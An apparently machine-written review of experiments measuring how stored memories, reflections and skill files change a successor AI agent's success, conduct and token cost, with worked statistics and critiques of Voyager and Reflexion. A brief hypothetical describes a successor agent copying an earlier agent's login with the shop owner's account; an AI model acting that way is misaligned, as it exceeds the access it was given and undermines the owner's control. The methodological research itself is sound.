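# How strongly loaded memories and skill files change a successor agent's behavior

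## What agents store, how a successor loads it, and what counts as an effect

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in steps. At each step, it might read a web page or run a command, then use the result to choose its next action. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools and instructions and runs this loop. Many agents can also save material during a run, such as notes on a mistake or code that worked. Stored state is anything an agent saves outside the model for later runs, and a successor is a later run that loads it, whether with the same model or a different one. People who build agents expect successors to do better with stored state than without it. Experimenters test this by comparing what agents do with the stored state, without it and with altered copies of it.

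The need for stored state comes from the way language models work. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, and in these systems the weights stay fixed from one run to the next. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the AI company's guide to its coding agent Claude Code, describes the practical result: every session begins with a fresh context window, the window being the text that the model can take in at once. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write the choice of an action as

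a_t ~ π_θ(a_t | I, o_t, m_t)

where θ stands for the weights, I for the standing instructions, o_t for what the agent observes at step t, and m_t for whatever it has retrieved from its store. The symbol ~ means that the action is a draw from a probability distribution. So if a successor runs on the same model with the same tools and instructions, and faces the same task, only two things can make it depart from its predecessor: what it loaded, and chance. If it runs on another model, the weights differ too, and the fair comparison is between that model with the stored state and that model without it.

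Chance alone can change an agent's score by several percentage points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software repair tasks. Nothing changed between the ten runs, but each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model always pick the most likely next token (word fragment), did not remove the spread. Pairs of runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then went on to different solutions. A memory that has no effect can therefore seem to add three points if the experimenter runs the agent only once with it and once without it.

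### The kinds of stored state

Suppose an agent has to export the March orders from an online shop's admin site. Afterwards, it could leave behind several different things.

An agent could keep its trajectory, the ordered record of what it observed, thought and did. A shortened trajectory might record that the agent opened Reports, set the dates to March 1–31, pressed Export, got a file with no rows, pressed Apply, pressed Export again and got 412 rows. Trajectories stored whole or nearly whole are raw experience, and they are long. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used web-agent trajectories with a median length of 103,886 tokens, so it split each one into single page visits, which had a median length of 7,261 tokens.

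A reflection is much shorter. The agent writes down why an attempt failed and what to do next time: "The file was empty because I pressed Export before Apply. Next time press Apply first." The best-known early system of this kind, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), adds these notes to the context of the next attempt.

A condensed lesson draws on several trajectories at once. After a dozen exports from different pages, a model might write: "Filters on this site take effect only after Apply. Check the row count before exporting." *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "condensed experience" for the summaries and lessons that a model distills from trajectories, successful or failed. The lesson is shorter and applies more widely, but it leaves out the 412 rows, the dates and the order of the clicks.

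A skill file, usually named SKILL.md, holds instructions for a whole kind of task. A person or a model can write it. One for the shop might look like this:

```
name: order-export
description: Use when a task asks for order data as a file.

1. Open Reports > Orders and set the date range.
2. Press Apply and wait for the row count to change.
3. Press Export.
4. Compare the rows in the file with the count on the page.
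```

The name and description indicate when the skill applies, and the numbered steps are the procedure. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists two other components: supplementary files such as templates and scripts, and guidance on checking the result, like step 4 here. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025 so that agents on different platforms can use the same skill.

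Finally, the agent could save a function, say `export_orders(start, end)`, which performs the clicks itself. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early example, a Minecraft agent with a searchable library of working programs. A successor that calls a function gets the same sequence of steps every time, whereas one that reads a lesson still has to turn it into actions and may do so badly. The model may not even need to read the code, because a script inside a skill can run without entering the context (Anthropic, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*).

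### From writing to use

Several steps separate the first agent's mistake from the successor's click on Apply. *Agent Memory* (2026) divides the process into seven stages, from ingestion to maintenance. Five are enough to follow the reflection about the empty file: an agent writes it, a store keeps it, a search retrieves it, the harness loads it into the context, and the successor acts on it. The reflection can lose its influence at any of these stages. To find where, *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) counts a stage as faulty when its input states a fact that the task needs and its output does not.

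The agent first writes the memory, and it may write "exports can fail, be careful" but leave out the Apply button. Agents often leave out such details when they don't know the future task. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a model's summaries of page visits averaged 323 tokens, compared with 9,228 for the originals. In 111 cases the summary no longer contained the answer to the later question, and it helped in 6 of those.

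The store can then damage a good record. Many systems merge new records into old ones, and a merge may drop a fact or bury it in a longer text that the search no longer finds. Retrieval is a larger hazard. Yang and colleagues ranked pools of roughly 900 to 1,000 page records by similarity to a question, and on average only 40% of the records that contained the answer came in the top ten, compared with about 1% by chance. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tested every combination of three ways of writing records and three ways of searching them. Accuracy on questions about long conversations varied by 20 points across the search methods and by only 3 to 8 points across the ways of writing.

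How a successor loads memories and skill files depends on the harness. With Anthropic's memory tool for developers, Claude checks a memory directory before starting a task. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main notes file, whichever limit comes first. For skills, the harness loads only names and descriptions at startup, and the model opens the full file if the skill seems relevant, so a good procedure with a vague description may never enter the model's context.

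Even then the successor may not act on it. Anthropic describes loaded notes as context rather than enforced configuration, with no guarantee that the model will follow them strictly. Yang and colleagues found that their model still failed on 54% of the questions for which the answer was in its context. When they planted a unique code in the same place, the model recovered it in all 22 cases, so it did not fail simply because it couldn't read such a long input.

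Which of these losses is largest depends on the system. Jiang and colleagues examined 467 wrong answers from a small model that answers questions about past conversations and pictures. They replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct output and checked which replacement restored the answer. This allowed them to trace 394 of the failures to a stage. Of these, 38% came from the answer stage, 34% from retrieval, 18% from writing and 10% from updating. Stored material can also reach the answer stage unchanged and still be wrong. In one of their examples, a record labels a picture of a wallflower as frangipani, and the agent later retrieves the record, cites it as evidence and returns the wrong picture.

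An experiment's result therefore depends on where the experimenter intervenes on the path from stored memory to changed behavior. Switching a whole memory system on and off measures the effect that remains after losses at every step. Placing one chosen memory directly in the context skips the search, so it will usually show a bigger effect than a deployed system would get from the same text.

### The memory effect

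The basic measurement is a subtraction. For a memory m, a task t and a score R,

ΔU(m,t) = R(t with m) − R(t without m)

with everything else the same in both arms, an arm being one of the conditions that an experiment compares. A positive value means that the memory helped and a negative one that it hurt.

Suppose an experimenter runs the export task ten times with the reflection about the Apply button and ten times without it. Seven runs with the reflection produce the right file, and four without it do. If R is the share of successes, ΔU = 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3. If 0.7 and 0.4 are the true success rates, a single run per arm would have made the reflection appear to help with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, to hurt with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, and to make no difference with probability 46%. Ten runs per arm give a better estimate, but the standard error of the difference is still about 0.21,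 which is large relative to the measured difference of 0.3. A hundred runs per arm reduce it to about 0.07.

The effect depends on the task as well as the memory. On a task without filters, the reflection might have an effect of zero. On a page where Apply clears a half-completed form, it might do harm, with three successes in ten compared with five in ten without it, an effect of −0.2. An experimenter who looked only at the average over the three tasks, +0.03, would call the reflection nearly useless, though it matters on two of them.

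"Everything else the same" takes more work than it seems to. Yang and colleagues, who use this definition, make the conditions explicit:

ΔU(m,t | F,p,s) = R(t | F with m at p; s) − R(t | F; s)

F is the filler, four other page records that are in the context in both arms, so the comparison is never with an empty context. p is the position where they insert the memory, and s is the random seed. Moving the memory within the context changed 10% of the labels (helped, unchanged or hurt). When they repeated 1,124 identical requests without the memory a day later, 82 scores changed, so they compare only arms from the same session. They also hid the later task from the model that wrote the memories, because otherwise a positive effect would show only that a model can copy an answer it was given.

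With these precautions, Yang and colleagues paired 60 memories with questions about those websites. When the memory contained the answer, accuracy rose from 11.5% without the memory to 46.0% with it. On comparable questions that the same memories did not answer, the average gain was 0.03. Compared within each memory, the gain was 0.33 larger on the questions it answered (95% interval 0.21 to 0.46). Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this result is partly a check on the method, because they chose the pairs in which the answer was present. Using the same procedure, they found no measurable effect on two coding benchmarks, one in software engineering and one in scientific programming.

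A ΔU of zero does not prove that the successor ignored what it loaded. In 53% of the pairs where the memory contained the answer, the model failed both with and without the memory, so ΔU was zero regardless of how the model used it. ΔU is also zero for a task that the model always solves. Experimenters narrow down the causes by adding arms such as a placebo (an irrelevant text of matching length and format) and an oracle (the one skill file that holds what the task needs, supplied without a search).

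### Success, conduct and cost

In most experiments R stands for task success, but the same subtraction works for other outcomes, such as conduct and resource use. Conduct is what the agent does on the way to the result, including which tools it uses, what it checks and whether it stays within its instructions. Resource use is the tokens, time and money the task takes. Each outcome can change without the others. For example, a trajectory in which an earlier agent logged in with the owner's account could lead a successor to do the same, while the final file and the resources used stay the same. Measuring only success would show no effect, but anyone responsible for the shop would still want to know about the login.

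Dong and colleagues recorded correctness separately from token use and time. They ran pairs of attempts at the same task with the same model and varied only the skill. The comparison run had either no skill or a similar one. Their final collection has 307 cases of harm. In 125, the run with the examined skill failed and the comparison run passed. In the other 182, both runs passed, but the examined skill increased both tokens and time and more than doubled at least one of them. Success rates alone would show no effect in these 182 cases. Excessive procedure explained 114 of them, most often needless verification (67 cases), so the extra tokens and time came largely from a change in what the agent did. Dong and colleagues searched specifically for cases of harm, so the 307 don't give a rate of harm for skills in general.

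Counting tokens can also reverse the conclusion about whether a memory system is worth using. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) tested three such systems on website tasks against a plain agent that could take 15 steps instead of 10. On a set of discussion-forum tasks with the model Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent and one of the memory systems both succeeded 47.5% of the time, but the memory system used 87,200 tokens per task and the plain agent 71,700. Across all four sets of tasks, the plain agent had a higher average success rate with each of the three models tested. Because the step limits differed, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, but it does test whether the tokens would be better used for extra steps. Token counts should include writing memories as well as reading them. When Yang and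 colleagues counted the tokens used to generate their short summaries, spread over about five uses each, the summaries no longer used fewer tokens than the full text.

The size of the effect matters especially where agents copy or succeed one another. Selection requires variation, heredity and differences in how far each variant spreads. A file that agents pass on and edit provides the first two, but it affects which agents persist only if it changes what they do. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) kept populations of 20 agents on one fixed model that differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, they replaced its prompt with an altered copy of a successful agent's. Over 25 rounds, arithmetic accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in a market that fined wrong answers, and fell from 37% to 10%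 in one that charged for tokens. In a third condition they removed agents at random, and on average only 6.7 of the 20 founding lines survived, so a text can spread through a population by luck. Selection can also act more easily on a system prompt than on a memory file, because every agent loads its system prompt, while a memory file must first be found and loaded. In the mathematical model in Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), populations that pass learned improvements to their descendants adapt faster than populations under selection alone, if the learning is effective enough.

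## Controls that separate the content of a memory from its mere presence

Comparing runs with and without a memory measures the effect of loading it, but doesn't show why the score changed. A skill file can add more than a thousand tokens to the context, it comes in a special format, and its presence suggests that the task needs a special procedure. Any of these could change what an agent does, even if the file's instructions were irrelevant to the task.

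Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, measured how much the added text matters by itself. They took 31 public skill files for web development and 50 programming projects of 20 tasks each, and picked out 117 combinations in which the skill covered the project's main technology. Four models attempted the projects with no skill, with the matching skill, and with an irrelevant skill whose length was within 5% of the matching one's. To keep the lengths comparable, only the main skill file went into the prompt, and any scripts or reference files went into the agent's working directory. The total effect of a skill then splits into two parts:

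matching − none = (irrelevant − none) + (matching − irrelevant)

The first part is the effect of adding that much text, and the second is the effect of the skill's content. In percentage points of tasks that the model passed within two attempts, the results were:

| Model | Total effect | Added text | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
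| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

Sonnet 4 lost 4.2 points with the matching skills and 3.3 with irrelevant ones. Shorter skills might therefore have avoided most of the loss, but a developer who saw only the total might conclude that the advice in the skills was wrong. With Qwen, useful content made up for about a third of the harm from the added text. Yang and Fan conclude that the content itself misled the other two models, but that is less certain because the content effects are only about one point each and the 95% interval for GPT-5.1's total effect (−3.4 to +0.5) includes zero.

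### What each control arm rules out

The simplest control is to delete the skill and run the task again. This is enough to decide whether the skill is worth installing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the skill's content, because everything that came with the file is removed too. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, put markers at the beginning and end of the skill text. The no-skill arm had only the task, so the difference between the arms includes any effect of the markers.

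One control empties the slot that holds a memory and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for the card game Slay the Spire 2 that allows this. For every important decision, the harness writes a fresh prompt from five slots, which hold fixed instructions, the legal moves, the rules of the game, summaries of past games and strategy skills. The experimenter can empty the skill slot and keep the other four. This is harder in an agent that keeps its whole transcript, because retrieved notes and old observations are mixed together in it. If the agent behaves differently with the slot empty, changes elsewhere in the prompt can't be the cause, but the shorter prompt could be.

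For the order-export skill in the earlier example, a placebo could be an equally long file on descaling a coffee machine, with a name, a description and four numbered steps. If the export succeeds as often with this file as with the real skill, the export instructions didn't cause the improvement. Huang used a guide to setting up office supplies rather than random strings, which might distract a model in ways that no real skill would. The guide's token count was within 1% of the real skill's. The experimenter also has to put the placebo directly into the prompt, because a model that could choose which files to open would probably never open it.

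A placebo changes the whole file at once, while smaller substitutions show which part matters. In *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave models logic and mathematics problems with a correct procedure under its own name, the same procedure under another name, and a different procedure under the correct name. The answers changed more reliably with the procedure than with the name. They also included a paraphrase to test whether wording alone mattered. Other experimenters shuffle or corrupt the stored text for a similar purpose.

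It is hard to change one property of a text and nothing else. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) used four new versions of each of 88 skill documents, ranging from abstract principles to step-by-step checklists. The experimenters checked every version against a list of the original's content to ensure that it left out nothing essential and added nothing unsupported. The versions could still differ in length, order, terminology and formatting.

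When the agent is given an oracle skill, the right file for the task, a failure can't be due to retrieval. An oracle skill also tests the experiment, because if even the right file makes no difference, the tasks may be unable to show a benefit from any skill.

Sometimes the experimenter can't remove the skill. Geng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Matter*, studied whether an outsider could reconstruct a company's secret skill by watching its agent work. An outsider can't uninstall the skill, so the researchers ran each task once as written and once after an instruction such as "Do not use any skills." They call the second condition "skill-disabled" for short, although the skill stays installed. The instruction is itself a treatment, because it adds text and may stop the agent from using other skills. The agent may also disobey it.

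Even a mild instruction about skills can both fix and cause failures. In an extra arm, Huang added an instruction that the task takes priority wherever it conflicts with the skill. The skill had turned success into failure in 23 task-model combinations, and the instruction reversed 12 of these. It also caused 8 failures in combinations that had succeeded both with and without the skill, and undid 4 of the skill's gains.

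### SkillCenter's four arms

Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCenter*, assembled a library of 216,938 skill files and tested when it helps. They combined removal, placebo and oracle controls with skills from an ordinary search. Their main test used about 2,000 programming and data-processing tasks with exact pass-or-fail checks. Each model answered in a single attempt with no skills, with the three skills whose titles best matched the task's keywords, or with three irrelevant skills of similar length. They analyzed only the kinds of task that the model could sometimes solve without skills.

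The oracle arm used separate tasks. Each depended on an arbitrary convention, such as an invented checksum, that appeared only in a skill file, so no model could work it out from the task. The numbers in parentheses in the table are tasks gained minus tasks lost, compared with using no skills.

| Model | Ordinary tasks | No skills | Retrieved skills | Placebo skills | Hidden-rule tasks, no skill | Hidden-rule tasks, oracle |
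|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 454 | 96% | 96% (+1) | 96% (+1) | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,979 | 87% | 83% (−77) | 84% (−57) | 0% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 499 | 93% | 91% (−9) | 91% (−7) | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 500 | 93% | 92% (−4) | 93% (0) | 0% | 99% |

Each model attempted the same tasks in every arm, so Sha and colleagues used the exact McNemar test, which is designed for paired results. The test sets aside every task with the same result in both arms and counts only the tasks whose result changed. If the skills had no effect, a change from failure to success would be as likely as the reverse, like heads and tails. For Sonnet 4.6, they report a net loss of 4 tasks and a p-value of 0.39, which corresponds to 4 tasks gained and 8 lost. The p-value is the probability that 12 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly:

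p = 2 × P(at most 4 heads in 12 tosses) = 2 × 794/4096 ≈ 0.39

Chance could easily produce Sonnet's loss, but Haiku's net loss of 77 tasks with retrieved skills has a p-value below 0.001. Sha and colleagues report no p-value for Haiku's net loss of 57 tasks with placebos, but their figures imply that it is at most about 0.02. Haiku failed about 257 tasks without skills, so placebos can have turned at most about 257 failures into successes. A net loss of 57 would then require about 314 successes to become failures. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. With fewer failures turned into successes, the same net loss would be even less likely to occur by chance.

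Irrelevant text therefore made Haiku worse, and Haiku solved only 20 fewer tasks, or one percentage point, with the retrieved skills than with the placebo. Sha and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two arms, and they attribute the loss to the extra text. However, the placebo was always the same three files, and different files might have lowered performance more or less.

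The hidden-rule tasks gave the opposite result. Sonnet 4.6 solved 99% of the 210 tasks with the right file and none with a placebo, a retrieved skill or no file, so the gain came from the file's content. With 207 tasks gained and none lost, the same test gives p = 2 × 0.5²⁰⁷, or about 10⁻⁶², which matches the reported value. But the size of the gain reflects how Sha and colleagues built the tasks. The result shows that Sonnet can apply a rule it has just read, but doesn't show how often real work depends on a rule the model doesn't know.

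They partly addressed this with 18 questions about details in real skills from the library, such as the dose of a reagent in a particular study. The four models answered none of them without the right skill, and 61% to 78% when given it directly. When the models got their skills through search, they still scored zero, even though the right skill was in the library. The search looked only at titles and returned unrelated files, including one on building software connectors. If the models had not also been tested with the right skill supplied directly, this result would have looked like evidence that the library was useless. All of these tests gave the model one attempt and no tools, so they don't measure how an agent uses a skill over many steps.

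### When the placebo has an effect

Huang's experiment had no oracle, and its result is harder to interpret. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent wrote four skills for data work, one each for cleaning data, writing database queries, running statistical tests and producing reports, and no one edited them. Nine model configurations then attempted 56 tasks, three times in each arm, and Huang counted a task as solved if at least two attempts succeeded. The success rate was 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with the full skill and 66.9% with the office-supply guide.

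The full skill beat the office-supply guide on 26 combinations of task and model and lost to it on 23 (p = 0.78), which gives no sign that the data-science content helped. Removing the worked examples, the reference notes or both didn't help either, and the averages of all the versions were within 1.2 points of each other.

Although the average was flat, individual results changed in both directions. Compared with no skill, the full version turned 19 failures into successes and 23 successes into failures. Some of those changes were probably due to chance, but others had a visible cause. In one task, the model had to fill in missing ages with the median, but the skill's reference notes recommended copying the previous value. With the notes in the prompt, the model followed them and failed.

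Half of the tasks also left little room for improvement. Without skills, the models averaged above 80% on 28 of the 56 tasks, and below 30% on another 11. Huang included no expert-written skill, so it isn't clear that even a good skill would have measurably raised scores on these tasks.

A placebo can also help. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) presents an exam for skill registries, the public directories from which people install skills. In one exam, a model had to turn a reporter's notes into a short news item. It passed only if every date, count, sum of money and similar detail was formatted as a published style skill required. The placebo was general news-writing advice with none of the graded rules.

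Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 9 of 44 items with the placebo and 1 of 44 without it. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL passed 8 of 68 with it and none without it. With the placebo, the models had begun to follow some rules that weren't in it. Haiku wrote sums of money in the required form in 10 of 26 items with the placebo and in none without it. Chettupalli and Dingari think that the placebo's advice framed the task as newsroom work and reminded the models of conventions they already knew, though the experiment can't confirm this.

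The published skill still did much better. Haiku passed 11 of 13 items with it and 1 of 13 without it. But what a comparison tests depends on the placebo. A placebo about the same activity tests whether specific rules add anything to general advice. Testing whether any relevant content helps requires a placebo about an unrelated activity, such as Huang's placebo about office supplies.

Deliberately bad advice can cause the same problem. Chettupalli and Dingari wrote a skill full of wrong shortcuts for a mathematics exam. Haiku did worse with it, as they intended. Nemotron's pass rate rose by 5.7 points over 600 pairs of attempts, although the lower bound on the effect was −2.1. Nemotron hit its 16,000-token limit on 35% of answers without the skill and on 1% with it. The skill included advice to avoid long calculations, so it probably helped by getting Nemotron to finish its answers within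 the limit.

### Sample size, pairing and clustering

In AgenticSTS, an agent won 3 of 10 games in its most basic form and 6 of 10 with strategy skills, but ten games per arm are too few to establish that the skills helped. The 95% intervals for the two win rates are 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%. By Fisher's exact test, the counterpart of McNemar's for unpaired runs, randomly dividing the 9 wins between two groups of ten games would give one group at least six wins 37% of the time. Cheng and colleagues describe their result as directional only. If the true win rates were 30% and 60%, an experimenter would need more than 40 games per arm, each typically lasting 80 minutes, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

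The 3-to-6 comparison also involves more than the skills, because the basic agent had a different prompt. With the fuller prompt and no skills, the agent won 4 of 10. Comparing those 4 wins with the 6 gives a p-value of about 0.66 on the same test. Pooling every arm with skills (18 wins in 30) against every arm without them (7 in 20) lowers the p-value only to 0.15.

Repeated runs matter even with many tasks, because an agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on another. Bjarnason and colleagues ran a coding agent that solved 34% of its tasks on an average run. At least one of five attempts succeeded on 53% of the tasks, and all five succeeded on only 16%, so the outcome varied between attempts on more than a third of the tasks.

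Pairing by task removes another source of noise. Some tasks are much harder than others, so if each arm gets a different sample, one arm can score higher just because its tasks were easier. When both arms get the same tasks, the difference between them depends only on the results that changed. In Huang's comparison of the full skill with no skill, the result changed in 42 of 504 combinations, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points. With two separate samples of 504, it would have been about 2.9.

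Those 504 results aren't independent. They come from 56 tasks, and a skill that contradicts one task may hurt all nine configurations on it. Huang therefore calculated the intervals with a bootstrap over tasks, which repeatedly draws whole tasks at random, each with all nine results, and recalculates the difference. The interval was −3.8 to +2.0 points, compared with about −3.3 to +1.7 if the 504 results were treated as independent. The correction is small here, but it could be much larger for an experiment with many runs on a few tasks. Huang's McNemar tests don't make this correction, so their p-values are probably somewhat too low.

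In simulations, Chettupalli and Dingari measured how often a statistical test would wrongly pass a useless skill. An ordinary paired test did so 5.1% of the time, close to its intended 5%. The rate rose to 10.7% when the tasks came in blocks of ten that shared a strong common effect, and to between 20% and 35% when the result was checked after every new task and testing stopped at the first significant one. They also estimated that a stricter test that allows early stopping would need 56 pairs of results for the median helpful skill in SkillsBench, a public collection of 87 tasks with a skill for each. The benchmark provides 18 pairs.

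### Position and timing

Adding a skill also moves everything that comes after it. In Huang's experiment the skill came before the task, so the task started about a thousand tokens later than in the no-skill arm. A placebo in the same place keeps the task where it was in the skill arm. The comparison then holds only for that position, because a skill in the system prompt might influence the agent more than one at the start of the user's message. Position also mattered in Yang and colleagues' experiments with web-page memories.

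The date of a run can affect its result because companies update their models and websites change their pages. When Cheng and colleagues compared their agent with two others, a game patch came out between the two batches of runs, so the agents played slightly different versions. Reusing an old no-skill score halves the cost of an experiment but is especially risky. Chettupalli and Dingari simulated testing a useless skill against an old score after the model had improved by about as much as a rise from 33% to 45% on a typical task. The useless skill passed 65% to 99% of the time, depending on the statistical test.

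They recommend running both arms at the same time, on the same tasks and in random order. In their simulations, this protected the result even when the model changed partway through the exam. The test they recommend passed a useless skill 2.5% of the time when the change affected both arms, compared with 15.5% when it affected only the arm with the skill.

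## The first ablations, and audits of whether stored code was reused

The best-known early agents with stored state date from 2023, when few experimenters used placebos or gave each arm the same amount of computation. Their developers relied mostly on ablations, removing one part of a system and measuring how the score changed. The agents usually did better with their stored state, but the ablations often didn't show why. In 2024 and 2025, other researchers checked two later systems that stored code and proofs for mathematics. The systems' solutions almost never reused the stored material, and the gains came mainly from extra computation.

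### Voyager

Voyager plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into better tools. Wang and colleagues built it on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, and writes a JavaScript function to carry it out. The harness runs the function in the game and returns any errors, along with feedback such as which materials are missing. A second instance of GPT-4 then reads the agent's inventory and surroundings and judges whether the task is complete. If it isn't, GPT-4 rewrites the function, for up to four rounds total. Voyager adds a function to its library only if it passes this check.

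A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, writes a description of each stored function. The harness indexes the function by the description's embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it, and the harness searches for the five functions whose descriptions best match that suggestion and the latest feedback from the game. GPT-4 receives the code of all five and can call or copy from them in the function it writes next. In a test of 309 searches, the top five results included the relevant function 96.5% of the time.

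Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times with the library and three times without it, for up to 160 rounds of prompting. Both versions crafted wooden, stone and iron tools in every run. The full version took an average of 6, 11 and 21 rounds to make them, and the version without the library took 7, 9 and 29. Only the full version crafted a diamond tool, in one run of three. Without the library, the agent also tended to stop finding new items in the later stages, which would make sense if stored functions matter most for complex tasks. But three runs of each version are too few to rule out chance, especially for a single diamond tool.

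The library also accounts for little of Voyager's best-known result, that it reached wooden tools 15.3 times as fast as AutoGPT, a popular agent that splits a goal into subgoals. AutoGPT needed 92 rounds and Voyager without the library needed 7, so Voyager was still 13 times as fast without it.

A second experiment comes closer to testing a successor. Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it had not attempted before, with a limit of 50 rounds. They also gave Voyager's library to AutoGPT. The table shows successes out of three attempts, with the average number of rounds per successful attempt in parentheses.

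| Task | AutoGPT | AutoGPT with Voyager's library | Voyager without library | Voyager with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 0/3 | 1/3 (39) | 2/3 (36) | 3/3 (19) |
| Golden sword | 0/3 | 1/3 (30) | 3/3 (30) | 3/3 (18) |
| Lava bucket | 0/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 (27) | 3/3 (21) |
| Compass | 0/3 | 2/3 (30) | 3/3 (26) | 3/3 (18) |

Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without the library and in all 12 with it, so there was little room for the library to raise the success rate. The library mainly made Voyager faster, reducing the averages from 26–36 rounds to 18–21.

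With Voyager's library, AutoGPT went from no successes to 4 in 12 attempts. Wang and colleagues concluded that other agents could use the library as a plug-and-play asset, and *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on agents in the physical world, still cites the transplant as evidence that a library can outlive the agent that built it. This evidence is weak, because Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09 even if all the attempts are treated as independent. Both agents also used GPT-4, so the transplant tested the library in a new harness but not with a new model. Later experiments with newer agents have tested a change of model. Voyager without a library also did far better than AutoGPT with one, so the rest of the harness mattered more.

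*When the World Is the Test Suite* also cites another Voyager ablation, in which the agent found 73% fewer items without the second GPT-4 instance that checks each task. The paper takes this to show that the test for admission to the library affects what an agent learns to reuse. But Voyager also uses the check to decide when to move on to a new task and when to try again. Removing it changes both the library and the agent's schedule, and either change could explain the drop.

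These experiments don't show how the functions helped, because Wang and colleagues compared scores and did not count calls to the functions. GPT-4 may have called them, or it may have read them as examples of working Minecraft code. Some of the published functions seem to build on others. For example, one for catching fish calls `craftFishingRod` if the agent has no rod. Others look too narrow to be useful often, such as `mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0`.

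A later Minecraft agent shows that a good library can greatly help a weak model. In *ODYSSEY*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) supplied 40 basic and 183 composite functions to agents running on open models. With these functions, the agent obtained a diamond within 15 minutes in all 120 test runs. Without them, a model with 8 billion parameters mostly failed to write code that ran. But the agent had not built this library from its own experience, so the result shows that good functions are valuable, not that an agent can produce them. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the original Voyager experiment. They ran Voyager only with cheaper models because they estimated that GPT-4 would cost thousands of dollars per experiment.

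### Reflexion

Reflexion, also from 2023, stores reflections instead of working code. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt by comparing it with the correct answer, applying a simple rule, running software tests or having another model judge it, depending on the task. After a failure, a model writes a reflection, the harness resets the task, and the agent tries again with up to three reflections in its context. In one text-based household game, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp and failed. Its reflection recorded that the lamp was on desk 1 and that the agent should go there first, and the second attempt succeeded.

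In this design the successor is the same model facing the same task, so a reflection can pass on where the lamp is. The experiments therefore don't test whether reflections help with new tasks. They also need a baseline that retries, because a second attempt can succeed by luck. Shinn and colleagues included one. The agent with reflections solved 130 of 134 household tasks within 12 trials, an improvement of 22 percentage points over an agent that restarted without reflecting. The agent without reflections stopped improving after six or seven trials.

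The question-answering ablation used 100 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer draws on several Wikipedia passages, and gave the model the right passages to test only its reasoning. The model got 61% right at first, and plain retries fixed none of the failures. Reflections raised accuracy by 14 points. Shinn and colleagues also tried putting the last failed attempt in the context without a reflection. Adding the reflection raised accuracy 8 points more than this, so it contributed something that the record of the failure did not. That difference is only eight questions, though, and part of it could come from the extra reasoning the model does when it writes a reflection, whether or not the next attempt uses the advice.

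Plain retries surprisingly fixed nothing, even though the model sampled its answers with some randomness. *VRL-Bench* (2026) revisits the same household and question-answering settings and reports that an agent with no reflections rose from 36% to 50% through retries alone. The 2023 baseline may therefore understate how well plain retries usually work.

For programming, the model wrote its own tests, ran its code against them and reflected on any failures. Shinn and colleagues removed each part in turn on 50 difficult problems in the language Rust:

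| Model writes and runs tests | Model reflects | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Neither part helped on its own. Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its code was already correct, so it kept editing and sometimes broke it. With tests but no reflection, it found errors but failed to fix them. These explanations are plausible, but each 8-point difference is four problems. Even if reflection had fixed four problems and broken none, the exact McNemar test would give p = 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125.

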